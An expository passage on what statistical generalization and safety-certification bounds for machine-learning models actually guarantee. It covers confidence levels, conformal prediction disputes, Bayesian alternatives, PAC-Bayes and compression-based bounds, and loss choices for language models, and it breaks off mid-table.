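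A simulation in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) shows δ as a share of samples. The controller keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front, using 10,000 sampled accelerations of the front car to decide how much sudden braking to allow for. The aim was to stay safe over the next ten time steps with probability at least 80%, for at least 85% of possible samples.

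Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, each with a new sample. The controller met the 80% target in 99.97% of trials when they added a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, but in only 52.23% without it. The conformal guarantee still holds without the margin, but only on average over samples, so the controller can miss the target for many of them. Each trial lasted only 1,000 time steps, so some of the misses may come from chance during the trial rather than a bad sample.

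### Adding δ to the error rate

There is one legitimate way to merge the two numbers. The developers fix a limit ε before the test and deploy the model only if its bound is at most ε. We then treat both the test sample and the next case as random. The model can be deployed and fail on the next case in two ways:

- The bound is false, which has probability at most δ.
- The bound is true, so the population risk is at most ε, and the model fails anyway. This has probability at most ε.

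The probability that the developers deploy the model and it fails on the next case is at most ε + δ. Braband and Schäbe's SIL 1 budget for a classifier is a sum of this kind.

For the shuttle, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.05 = 0.0501, almost all of it from δ. If the developers need a sum of at most 0.0001, they could choose δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.00009. They would then need about 128,000 encounters without a miss instead of 30,000.

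The sum is pessimistic because it assumes that a model with a false bound fails every time. For a test that allows no misses, we can directly calculate the probability that a classifier with miss rate q passes n independent encounters and then misses the next person. This probability is q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most about 0.37/n for any q, or 0.000012 for 30,000 encounters.

Both figures are averages over possible test samples, so they do not limit the risk of the one model in use. A combined figure of 5% could mean that 19 out of 20 tests lead to a good shuttle and the other leads to one that repeatedly fails to detect people. It does not mean that the shuttle fails to detect one person in 20.

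### Why a tiny δ is cheap

The test-set bound contains the square root of ln(1/δ), which grows very slowly as δ shrinks. With 10,000 test photographs, the margins are as follows.

| δ | Margin | Bound if the classifier mislabels 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 points | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 points | 3.5% |
| one in a million | 2.6 points | 4.6% |
| one in a billion | 3.2 points | 5.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.3 points | 6.3% |

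Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, little more than doubles the margin. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use 10⁻¹⁶ and consider the remaining doubt too small to matter in practice.

The failure probability δ covers only the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone let training photographs into the test set. Then there is a 1% chance that the theorem does not apply, and reducing δ from one in a million to 10⁻¹⁶ does not change that. A reader who sees "99.9999% confidence" on a certificate can infer that the developers accepted a slightly wider margin, but not how carefully they collected the data.

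### Many certificates at once

A small δ is more useful when there are many bounds. If developers certify 1,000 models separately at δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of the bounds will be false. If the tests are independent and each bound has the full 5% chance of being false, the probability that all 1,000 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. If the developers use one test set for all the models, the average is still at most 50, but the false bounds may cluster, so that most test sets produce none and a few produce hundreds.

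Among models certified as meeting a safety limit, the share that don't meet it can be much higher than 5%. Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and companies submit 1,000 shuttle classifiers, of which 900 have a miss rate just above the limit and 100 almost never miss anyone. A regulator certifies each classifier that gets through 30,000 encounters without a miss. About 45 of the 900 pass by luck, along with nearly all of the 100 good ones. So about 45 of the 145 certificates, or 31%, are false.

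*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves that this kind of test accepts an unsafe control policy with probability at most δ. The probability that an accepted policy is unsafe is different, because it also depends on how many of the submitted policies are unsafe.

The developers can make all 1,000 bounds hold at once with 95% probability by dividing δ among them. With 10,000 test examples per model, this raises the margin only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter correction for m independent tests, which replaces δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

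One experiment tested 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg. Each plan was run 30 times to compute a bound on its cost, and the plan with the lowest bound was chosen. The allowed chance of error was 20%. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan was false more than 20% of the time. The corrected bound, which allows each plan an error probability of about 1.1%, stayed within the 20% limit.

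*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) takes a similar approach to rules for clinical decisions. Its safety statements hold for all candidate rules at once, so they remain valid when someone picks the most useful rule that passes. This guarantee does not cover the estimate of how useful that rule is.

### The dispute over conformal prediction

A method can reach its confidence level by making empty statements, as the inspector with the die does. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that three papers on the safety of control systems overlooked this.

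Lin and Bansal start with a neural network that identifies a set of supposedly safe starting states, for instance for three vehicles that must not collide. They draw states from the set, simulate what happens from each and count how many end in a collision. In one example, 731 out of 3,684,118 did, and they concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They derived this from training-conditional conformal prediction, a version of conformal prediction with a separate confidence level for the calibration sample.

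The second paper, *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024), applies Lin and Bansal's method to systems that engineers know only through a simulator, including a four-legged robot. In the third, Vincent and colleagues remark that conformal prediction gives the same limit on a robot's failure probability as a standard binomial method.

Coppola and Mazo's counterexample uses a calibration sample of two states. The unknown share of states that are unsafe is b. Each unsafe state has a score of 1, and each safe state has a score of 0. For each possible score of a new state, the method calculates a p-value by counting the calibration scores that are at least that high, adding 1 and dividing by 3. It then predicts the set of scores whose p-value exceeds a chosen level.

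The outcome "safe" always has a p-value of 1. The outcome "unsafe" has a p-value of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the sampled states are unsafe. If the level is at least 2/3 but below 1, the method therefore predicts "safe or unsafe" when both sampled states are unsafe, and "safe" otherwise.

A theorem Vovk proved in 2012 implies that, for any number E fixed in advance, at least a fraction E² of samples produce a predicted set that contains the outcome of a new case with probability at least 1 − E. With E = 0.9, the set contains the outcome at least 10% of the time for at least 81% of samples.

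Suppose that 95% of states are unsafe. Both sampled states are then unsafe about 90% of the time, and the method predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right. For the other 10% of samples, it predicts "safe", which is right for only 5% of new cases. The method exceeds its required 81%, but only because of the samples for which it predicts "safe or unsafe". Coppola and Mazo confirmed the pattern by simulating 50,000 pairs of states for each of 99 values of E.

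The theorem describes how often the predicted sets are good enough. It does not give a probability for b, the true share of unsafe states, after one particular sample. For example, if b is 95%, an engineer could still draw one safe and one unsafe state and see the prediction "safe". The theorem does not justify concluding from this sample, with 81% confidence, that b is at most 90%.

Coppola and Mazo instead recommend a binomial confidence interval, such as Clopper and Pearson's from 1934. Its upper limit is the largest unsafe share for which a count of k or fewer unsafe states has probability at least δ. The limit falls below the true share in at most a fraction δ of samples, whatever the true share is. It is the right tool for the engineer's question because it bounds b itself and adjusts to the number of failures.

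| Unsafe states among the two sampled | Conformal prediction for a new state | Binomial upper limit on the unsafe share, 81% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | 56% |
| 1 | safe | 90% |
| 2 | safe or unsafe | 100% |

Their criticism of the reasoning is sound, but they go too far in calling the three papers "therefore incorrect", because the safety figures have other support. Lin and Bansal's formula is the same as the condition for the Clopper–Pearson limit, so their limit is valid for any set of states fixed before sampling. They also derive it by scenario optimization. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) has since connected that method to conformal prediction more generally. Vincent and colleagues prove their limit directly from the binomial distribution and mention conformal prediction only afterwards.

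Even the two-sample method gives a valid confidence interval if the engineer reads "safe or unsafe" as no claim and "safe" as the claim that at most 90% of states are unsafe. If the true share is above 90%, the engineer makes this false claim for at most 19% of samples. The interval is less precise than the binomial one, which lowers the limit to 56% when both sampled states are safe.

The safe share, like the population risk, is fixed. Lin and Bansal's statement that it has a Beta distribution (a standard family for proportions) once k is known therefore does not follow. Coppola and Mazo also object that Lin and Bansal let the limit in the theorem depend on the sample.

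Other researchers continued to use the disputed derivation. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) appeared three months after the criticism and relies on the same conformal guarantee. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) also sets the conformal level from k and then uses a Beta distribution.

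### Bayesian alternatives

An assessor may still want to know how likely this bound is to be false, given this sample. They can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but they need a prior distribution over the possible error rates.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, try to get such an answer without choosing a prior. They object that standard conformal methods control the average loss over many unobserved data sets, when the assessor has one observed data set. They sort the n observed losses from lowest to highest, which cuts the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. Before anyone sees the losses, every way of cutting the range is equally likely, whatever distribution the data come from. Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst case by assigning each gap the loss at its upper end, and the last gap the maximum possible loss. Multiplying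 each loss by the random width of its gap and adding the results gives a distribution for the upper limit on the expected loss.

In the shuttle's test, all 30,000 losses are 0 and the maximum loss is 1, so the upper limit is the width of the last gap. This width averages 1/30,001, or about 0.003%, and is below 0.01% with probability 95%. Standard conformal methods use only the average, although the width has a 37% chance of exceeding it.

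The 95% figure is the same as in the test-set bound, but Snell and Griffiths interpret it as a probability given the observed data. With k failures, their method produces the same Beta distribution as Lin and Bansal's theorem, so the theorem makes more sense as a Bayesian statement.

Snell and Griffiths present their result as valid for the worst possible prior, but this seems to be true of only part of the prior. They allow any pattern of losses within the gaps but keep the gap widths equally likely after seeing the losses. Someone almost sure beforehand that the classifier was bad would not do that, and would still have doubts after a clean test.

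Reliability engineers deal with this through conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of a prior and calculates with the worst prior that fits it. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the shuttle's miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and assumes nothing else. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, how sure can the assessor be that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000?

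The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the rest just above 1 in 10,000. A clean test has probability 0.74 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shuttle meets its limit is then at least

0.74θ / (0.74θ + 0.05(1 − θ)).

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Lowest probability after the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 |
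|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

All four assessors saw the same test, and the test-set bound has δ = 0.05 for each of them. The assessor in the first row can still reasonably think the shuttle probably exceeds its limit.

This method requires someone to justify θ, perhaps with records of similar classifiers or evidence about how the developers work. A developer and a regulator may well disagree about it. The assessor also needs an opinion about rates well below the limit. If the assessor states only a 50% belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst prior puts half the probability exactly at that rate and half just above it. Any test results would be almost equally likely at either rate, so even 30 million encounters without a miss would leave the guaranteed probability at 50%.

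## Which model the bound is about

The shuttle's test-set bound applies to the classifier inside the shuttle, because the developers froze that classifier before testing it. Many published bounds apply to something slightly different. Some limit the average error over many training runs, some limit the error of a predictor chosen at random for each input, and others apply to a compressed copy of the network. Readers can easily mistake these for bounds on the model the developer ships.

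### Averages over training runs

An in-expectation bound limits the average risk, or the average generalization gap, over all the training samples that a developer might have drawn. The best-known example is from Xu and Raginsky in 2017. It uses the mutual information I(S; W) between the training sample S and the trained model W, which measures how much someone could learn about the sample by looking at the model. An algorithm that ignores its data has a mutual information of zero. For losses between 0 and 1,

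average of ( R(W) − R̂(W) ) ≤ √( I(S; W) / (2n) ),

where the average covers both the training samples and any random choices the algorithm makes.

A model chosen from |H| candidates contains at most ln|H| nats of information about its sample. For the factory's 1,000-bit classifiers and 50,000 photographs, the average gap is therefore at most √(693/100,000), or 8.3 percentage points. This is almost equal to the margin of the training-set bound, but the formula has no δ because it bounds the average gap over samples, not the gap for any particular sample.

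Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, point out that nobody can compute the mutual information from a single training set, because it depends on the joint distribution of samples and models. A developer has to use an upper limit such as ln|H| instead. They distinguish three kinds of bound:

| Kind of bound | What it averages over | What it covers |
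|---|---|---|
| In-expectation bound | samples and the algorithm's random choices | the training procedure |
| Tail bound on the expectation | the algorithm's random choices | a randomized predictor, for most samples |
| Tail bound | neither | the one trained model, for most samples and random choices |

Suppose a training procedure returns a perfect model in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run, it returns a model that has memorized its training photographs and mislabels every new one. The average risk across runs is 1%, so an in-expectation bound of 1% is true, even though each model has a risk of either 0% or 100%. Training error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Shawe-Taylor (2023) warns in *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning* that the mean can mislead because a learner has only one sample.

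Markov's inequality converts an average risk into a weak statement about single runs. If the average risk is 1%, the share of runs with a risk of at least a is at most 0.01/a.

| Risk of the trained model | Largest possible share of runs that reach it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

No better conversion exists without further information, because a procedure could have a risk of 10% in one run out of ten and zero in the others. At δ = 0.05, an average risk of 1% guarantees only that the risk is at most 20%, and at δ = 0.01 it guarantees nothing. A high-probability bound, such as the test-set bound, is far less sensitive to δ.

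A bound on the average gap is even weaker, because runs in which the training error exceeds the risk can cancel out runs with a large gap.

The average over training runs is the right quantity for a company that trains a separate model for each of 1,000 factories and cares about the total number of mistakes. A developer with a single model can catch a bad run with a small test, because a model with a risk of 10% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 fresh photographs without a mistake.

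### Certification-enhanced bounds

A recent method produces a statement that is especially easy to misread because it contains both an average and a confidence level. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) starts from algorithmic stability, meaning how much a trained model's loss changes when someone replaces one training example. If the loss barely changes, the model can't depend much on any single example, and its average gap is small.

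Earlier researchers derived stability from assumptions about the loss and the training algorithm. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute it with Abstract Gradient Training, which repeats the training with an interval in place of each weight. The intervals contain every value the weights could have reached if up to k of the n training examples had been different. Passing an input through the network with these intervals gives a range that must contain the loss on that input, so replacing up to k training examples can change the loss by at most the width of the range.

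They then search for the largest effect over all possible training sets, but discount sets that are unlike the developer's. An effect for a set that differs from it in k examples counts only e^(−βk) times as much. If B is the largest discounted effect, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the developer's sample,

average gap over all samples ≤ B · exp( β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8 ).

With their default of β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any sample size.

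The 95% here is the chance that the sample yields a valid limit on the average gap. A reader may mistake it for the chance that the developer's model has a small gap, but the model trained on that sample could still be one of the runs with a large gap.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker are clear about this, and they suggest that certificates for the realized gap (the gap of the one trained model) may be more relevant in practice. They give one such bound, which they call considerably looser:

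realized gap ≤ γ(1 + √(2n ln(1/δ))) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

M is the range of the loss, and γ is the most that replacing the whole training set could change the loss on any input. With 500 training examples, as in most of the paper's experiments, and δ = 0.05, the formula multiplies γ by about 56. The bound is therefore vacuous unless replacing the whole training set would change the loss on every input by less than 1.7% of its range. This seems to rule out any model that has learned much from its data.

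Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds on the average gap that are orders of magnitude tighter than other provably valid ones. A rival method that relies on numerical approximation repeatedly gave values below the true gap. Their tests include hate-speech detection with language models such as Gemma and Llama, but the certified part is a small classifier with 16 hidden units that takes the language model's output as input. The language model stays fixed. The bounds get looser as the classifier gets deeper.

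### Coverage from one calibration sample

Marginal coverage in conformal prediction is also an in-expectation guarantee, because it averages over calibration samples. Suppose the factory uses split conformal prediction to give an interval for each part's strength that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 100 calibration parts, the method makes the intervals just wide enough to contain the true values for 91 of them.

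Once the factory has its calibration sample, the coverage on future parts is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Across different calibration samples, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 91 and 10, provided no two parts have the same prediction error. Its mean is 90.1% and its standard deviation about 3 percentage points, however good or bad the model is.

About 45% of calibration samples therefore give less than 90% coverage, and about one in 18 gives less than 85%. This largely explains why Lee and colleagues' cruise controller missed its target for almost half of the samples when they left out the margin. More data reduces the spread, and with 1,000 calibration parts the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point.

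A factory that wants 90% coverage from the calibration sample it has can widen its intervals. If it widens them until they contain the true value for 96 of the 100 calibration parts, coverage falls below 90% for only 2.4% of calibration samples.

### Randomized predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound does hold for most individual training samples, but it averages over models. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues attribute to McAllester, with prior distribution P and probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over models satisfies

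average of R(h) over Q ≤ average of R̂(h) over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose the factory trains a network on 50,000 photographs and defines Q by adding a little random noise to each weight. Networks drawn from Q mislabel 2% of the training photographs on average, and KL(Q‖P) is 100. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.3 points and the bound is 5.3%.

The 5.3% applies to a randomized predictor, so the inspection system would have to add new noise to the weights for every photograph, and it might classify the same part as sound one time and defective the next. Developers normally ship the network at the centre of Q, without the noise, and the bound does not cover that network. Any single network has probability zero under Q, so it could be wrong on every photograph without changing the average error over Q. In practice, the central network usually does at least as well as its noisy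 neighbours, but this does not follow from the theorem.

The factory can get a bound for a fixed predictor by letting the models vote. If the majority vote is wrong on a photograph, at least half of the models, weighted by Q, must be wrong on it too. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the average error rate, or 10.6% here. The factor of two is sometimes necessary. If 51% of the models are wrong on the same tenth of the photographs and all are right on the rest, the average error is 5.1% and the vote's error is 10%. In other cases the vote's error is far below the bound, and it is zero if a different 5% of the models are wrong on each photograph.

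Shawe-Taylor uses this argument for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers. By symmetry, the classifier at the centre of Q always agrees with the majority vote, so the doubled bound also covers that noise-free classifier. A deep network is not linear in its weights, so the network at the centre of Q can disagree with the vote. For the bound to apply, the factory would then have to run many noisy networks on each photograph and count their answers.

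The factory could also draw one network from Q and keep it. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound says little about that network. By Markov's inequality, up to 10% of draws could have a risk of 53% or more. Disintegrated bounds are designed for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q, and the new formula replaces that average with the value for the one network drawn. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same spread and KL(Q‖P) is 100, this value is typically within about 14 of 100. At 114, the margin is 3.5 points instead of 3.3, a small increase in exchange for a bound on a single network. However, δ now has to account for unlucky draws of the network as well as unlucky training samples, and the factory has to ship the noisy network it drew. Valle-Pérez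 and Louis's bound also applies to a single random draw.

### Compressed copies

Compression shortens a model's description, which lowers its training-set bound, but the bound then applies to the compressed model rather than the original. Than and Phan (2025) make this criticism of earlier bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. Researchers had quantized the models (stored each weight in fewer bits), compressed them or fine-tuned them to get useful values. Many of these bounds also limit a loss in bits per token rather than an error rate.

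Suppose a developer reduces a language model's weights from 16 bits each to 2. The model's description is now an eighth as long, but each weight can take only four values instead of 65,536, so the model may answer many questions differently. A bound on the error of the 2-bit version therefore does not limit the error of the 16-bit version.

For example, a developer might ship Bagnall and Stewart's more accurate 16-bit digit classifier but quote the lower training-set bound of 22.7% that they certified for their 2-bit network. The 16-bit network's error is probably below 22.7%, but the 2-bit network's bound doesn't show this. The developer could ship the 2-bit network and accept more mistakes, or prove a result relating the two networks.

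### Certifying a network through a stand-in

Bazinet and colleagues take the second route. Let f be the network that the developer wants to certify, and let h be a simpler stand-in with a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must give different answers, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

The developer estimates the last term by running both models on fresh inputs and counting the disagreements. This requires no labels, because it doesn't matter which model is right. The test-set bound then limits the true disagreement rate. If each of the two bounds fails with probability δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

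Suppose the factory's compressed classifier has an error bound of 10.3%, and the original disagrees with it on 1% of 10,000 unlabelled photographs. With the usual margin of 1.2 points, the disagreement rate is at most 2.2%, so the original's error is at most 12.5%.

Bazinet and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and on ResNet-18, a larger image network, for CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of the training data to measure disagreement and computed the bounds with δ = 0.01.

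| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on test data, for comparison | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Stand-in trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed stand-in | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Stand-in trained on examples that an algorithm selected | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Randomized stand-in with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Than and Phan's bound, with no stand-in | 86.55% | 90.58% |
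| Bound based on the size of the weights, with no stand-in | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

The row for the randomized stand-in also shows a way around the problem with PAC-Bayes bounds, because the certified network is a fixed one.

The method can give a better model a worse bound. On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of less than 6% and a bound of 35.06%, while the compressed network had a test error of 15% and a bound of 20.15%. The two networks disagree mostly on photographs that the original classifies correctly and the compressed network does not, but each disagreement still raises the original's bound.

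The simplest stand-in, which has a test-set bound, gave the best results. This suggests testing the original network directly if labels are available. The disagreement sets contained about 10,800 digits and 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, all with labels available. If the networks made mistakes on them at the same rate as on the test data, test-set bounds would be about 0.7% for the digits and 6.5% for CIFAR-10. The stand-in method is therefore most useful when inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. In the digit experiment, one to two thousand unlabelled images were enough, and adding more hardly improved the bound.

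Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they had trained to tell positive from negative product reviews. They trained small stand-ins, with descriptions of about 2 kilobytes, to copy the models' answers. The loss was a measure of error capped at 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, not far below the cap. Its stand-in was a poorer copy, and Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that good stand-ins for very complex models can be hard to find.

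The disagreement bound is also useful by itself, for example to check what quantization does to a model. Bazinet and colleagues found that DistilBERT and GPT-2 could be reduced to 4 bits per weight with a disagreement bound of about 2%, but that they performed much worse at 2 bits. The quantized models were still too large for a non-vacuous bound of their own. Heavier compression gives a shorter description but tends to produce a copy that behaves less like the original.

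### A disputed bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan aim to certify a trained network directly, without held-out labels or a stand-in network. They divide the space of possible inputs into regions (200 in their experiments), and the choice of regions must not depend on the training data. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how many training examples fall in each region.

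Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest network had 645 million weights. For ResNet-50, with a test error of 23.9%, the bound was 49.8% with randomly placed regions and 39.6% with regions based on separate validation photographs. For ConvNeXt Large, with a test error of 15.6%, the bounds were 40.5% and 30.3%. Than and Phan describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks of this size.

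Bazinet and colleagues call the bounds vacuous. They object that Than and Phan originally derived the regions from the training set, which seems to violate the theorem's condition. With random regions, which meet the condition, they got vacuous values on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The values in the table above come from regions based on the disagreement set and are close to the 90% error of random guessing. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since ImageNet has more than 20 times as many training images as either data set.

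A more serious problem is that the term Than and Phan add to the training error does not depend on the network. With random regions, it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. A program that stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random for all others would have zero training error, so its bound would be 36.65%, but it would mislabel about 99.9% of new photographs. The same would happen with practically any training sample. The theorem covers this program because it allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it cannot be true as stated. The mistake seems to come from a step in the proof that replaces the trained model with a fixed one.

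The theorem would be unnecessary for a model that was fixed in advance, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only about 0.1 percentage points with 1.28 million photographs at δ = 0.05.

All 30 networks have test errors below their bounds, but the evidence for this is ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation photographs, not the theorem. If nobody had used those photographs to choose the networks, a test-set bound would limit each network's error to within about half a percentage point of its measured value.

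## Which loss the bound is about

Even a bound on the exact network a developer ships limits only the loss used in its proof, which is often not the error that matters. A factory that uses a classifier cares about wrong labels, for example, but the proof may use a smoother function of the classifier's scores. A bound for a language model usually limits a loss that depends on the probability the model gave to the next word.

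### Why proofs use a stand-in

The first reason is that most training procedures adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and the 0–1 loss gives them no direction because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every predicted label the same. Developers therefore train with a smooth substitute, most often the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

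The second reason is that the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the loss to have a maximum, and the log loss has none. Suppose a classifier is perfect except on one photograph in 100,000, where it gives the true label a probability of e^(−1,000,000). Its population risk is 10 nats, far worse than the 0.69 nats from giving each of two labels a probability of 1/2. But about 90% of samples of 10,000 photographs contain no such photograph, so the classifier's loss on them is zero.

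Proofs therefore cap the loss. If the capped loss ranges from 0 to M, the margin is M times as large as for the 0–1 loss. Bazinet and colleagues raised the probability of each of ten labels to at least one in 10,000, which capped the log loss at 9.21 nats. They bounded both the error rate and the capped log loss of their image networks, so we can compare the two.

When a network predicts the wrong label, it gives that label at least as much probability as the true one. The true label then has a probability of at most one half, so the log loss on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The error rate is therefore at most the average log loss divided by 0.693. The table applies this rule to the bounds for handwritten digits.

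| Stand-in network | Direct bound on the error rate | Bound on the log loss | Error limit implied by the log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 0.074 nats | 10.7% |
| Compressed | 3.45% | 0.176 nats | 25.3% |
| Trained on examples that an algorithm selected | 3.90% | 1.267 nats | 100% |
| Randomized, with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 0.259 nats | 37.4% |

The third method beats the fourth on errors but does far worse on log loss. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best direct bound on the error rate was 17.36%, while the best log-loss bound, 0.686 nats, implies only that the error rate is at most 98.9%.

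### When the swap is safe

A bound on a stand-in loss also limits the error rate if the stand-in is at least as large as the 0–1 loss on every input. Margin and ramp losses meet this condition. Suppose the inspection classifier gives each part a score between −1 and 1 and labels it "defective" if the score is positive. The margin m is the score for a defective part and minus the score for a sound one, so it is positive when the label is right. With a threshold γ, such as 0.2, the losses are:

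| Loss | m ≤ 0 (wrong) | 0 < m < γ (barely right) | m ≥ γ (clearly right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp loss | 1 | 1 − m/γ | 0 |
| Margin loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ramp loss is convenient because it has a maximum and changes gradually. If two networks' scores differ by a small amount c, their ramp losses differ by at most c/γ, which helps a proof cover infinitely many similar networks at once. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of its training photographs and gets another 5% barely right. Its margin loss on the sample is 7%, so if the complexity term is 6 points, its true error rate is at most 13%. Using the margin loss in place of the training error rate raises the bound by up to 5 points, but the result is still a valid bound on the true error rate.

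Other surrogate losses are smaller than 1 on some wrong answers. For the squared loss (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label, the loss on a wrong answer may be only 0.25, so a bound of 5% on this loss allows an error rate of 20%.

The bounds for product reviews in the previous section need a similar correction. Bazinet and colleagues used a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small deviations and linear for larger ones. Its cap of 0.18 suggests that they applied it to 1 − p, in which case a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.08. DistilBERT's bound of 0.059 then allows an error rate of up to 74%, and GPT-2's bound of 0.152 does not limit the error rate. Their direct bounds on the error rate were below 50% for both models.

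### Log loss in language models

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The log loss is 1 bit if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave that token a probability of 1 in 1,024. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. Researchers call a log-loss bound non-vacuous if it is lower than this.

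To cap the loss, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, introduced prediction smoothing. They mix the model's probability p for each token with a uniform guess over all V tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α)·p + α/V.

Smoothing the model's predictions with weight α caps the loss at log₂(V/α), where V is the vocabulary size. A larger α lowers this cap and so shrinks the margin the bound adds to the training loss, but it also raises the training loss. The α used is the one that gives the lowest bound. Smoothing does not change which token the model ranks first.

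Lotfi and colleagues bounded the log-loss of a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 at 12.12 bits and directly bounded the error rate of its top guess at 96.41%. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its log-loss on new data was 10.53 bits, versus 4.35 for the ordinary model. The two bounds can also move in opposite directions. Going from 124 million to 849 million weights lowered the log-loss bound to 12.01 bits but raised the error bound to 96.51%.

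Those bounds treat each document as one data point because the tokens within it depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gets far more data points by using single tokens, but it bounds a different quantity, the expected loss if the next token after each context in the training data were redrawn. The bound does not cover new contexts.

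Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this approach. In their illustration, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, at 3.8 nats (5.5 bits), which is well below the loss from random guessing. They concede that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its log loss on natural text. For safety this seems clearly right, since a harmful reply is text the model generates, usually in a context that was not in its training data.

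### From bits to errors

The earlier conversion is simpler in bits. A wrong top guess costs at least 1 bit, so

error rate of the top guess ≤ log loss in bits per token.

A bound of 0.3 bits would limit the error rate to 30%, but a bound of 1 bit or more wouldn't limit it at all. A high loss also doesn't show that the model makes many errors. A model could rank the right token first every time and still have a loss of nearly 15.6 bits if it gave that token only slightly more probability than each of the others.

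Even the error rate of the top guess is a poor measure of mistakes, because many sentences have several good continuations. If the text continues with "lovely" and the model's top guess was "nice", the guess counts as an error.

### Sparse Semantic Dimension

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, offer certificates for language models. They insert a sparse autoencoder into one layer and leave the model's weights unchanged. This small network rewrites the layer's activity using only the 64 strongest features from a dictionary of thousands. The main parts of their bound are the loss with the autoencoder inserted, the average change in loss it causes, and a complexity term for the number of ways to choose the pool of features in use. They evaluated the bound on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

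| Bits per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
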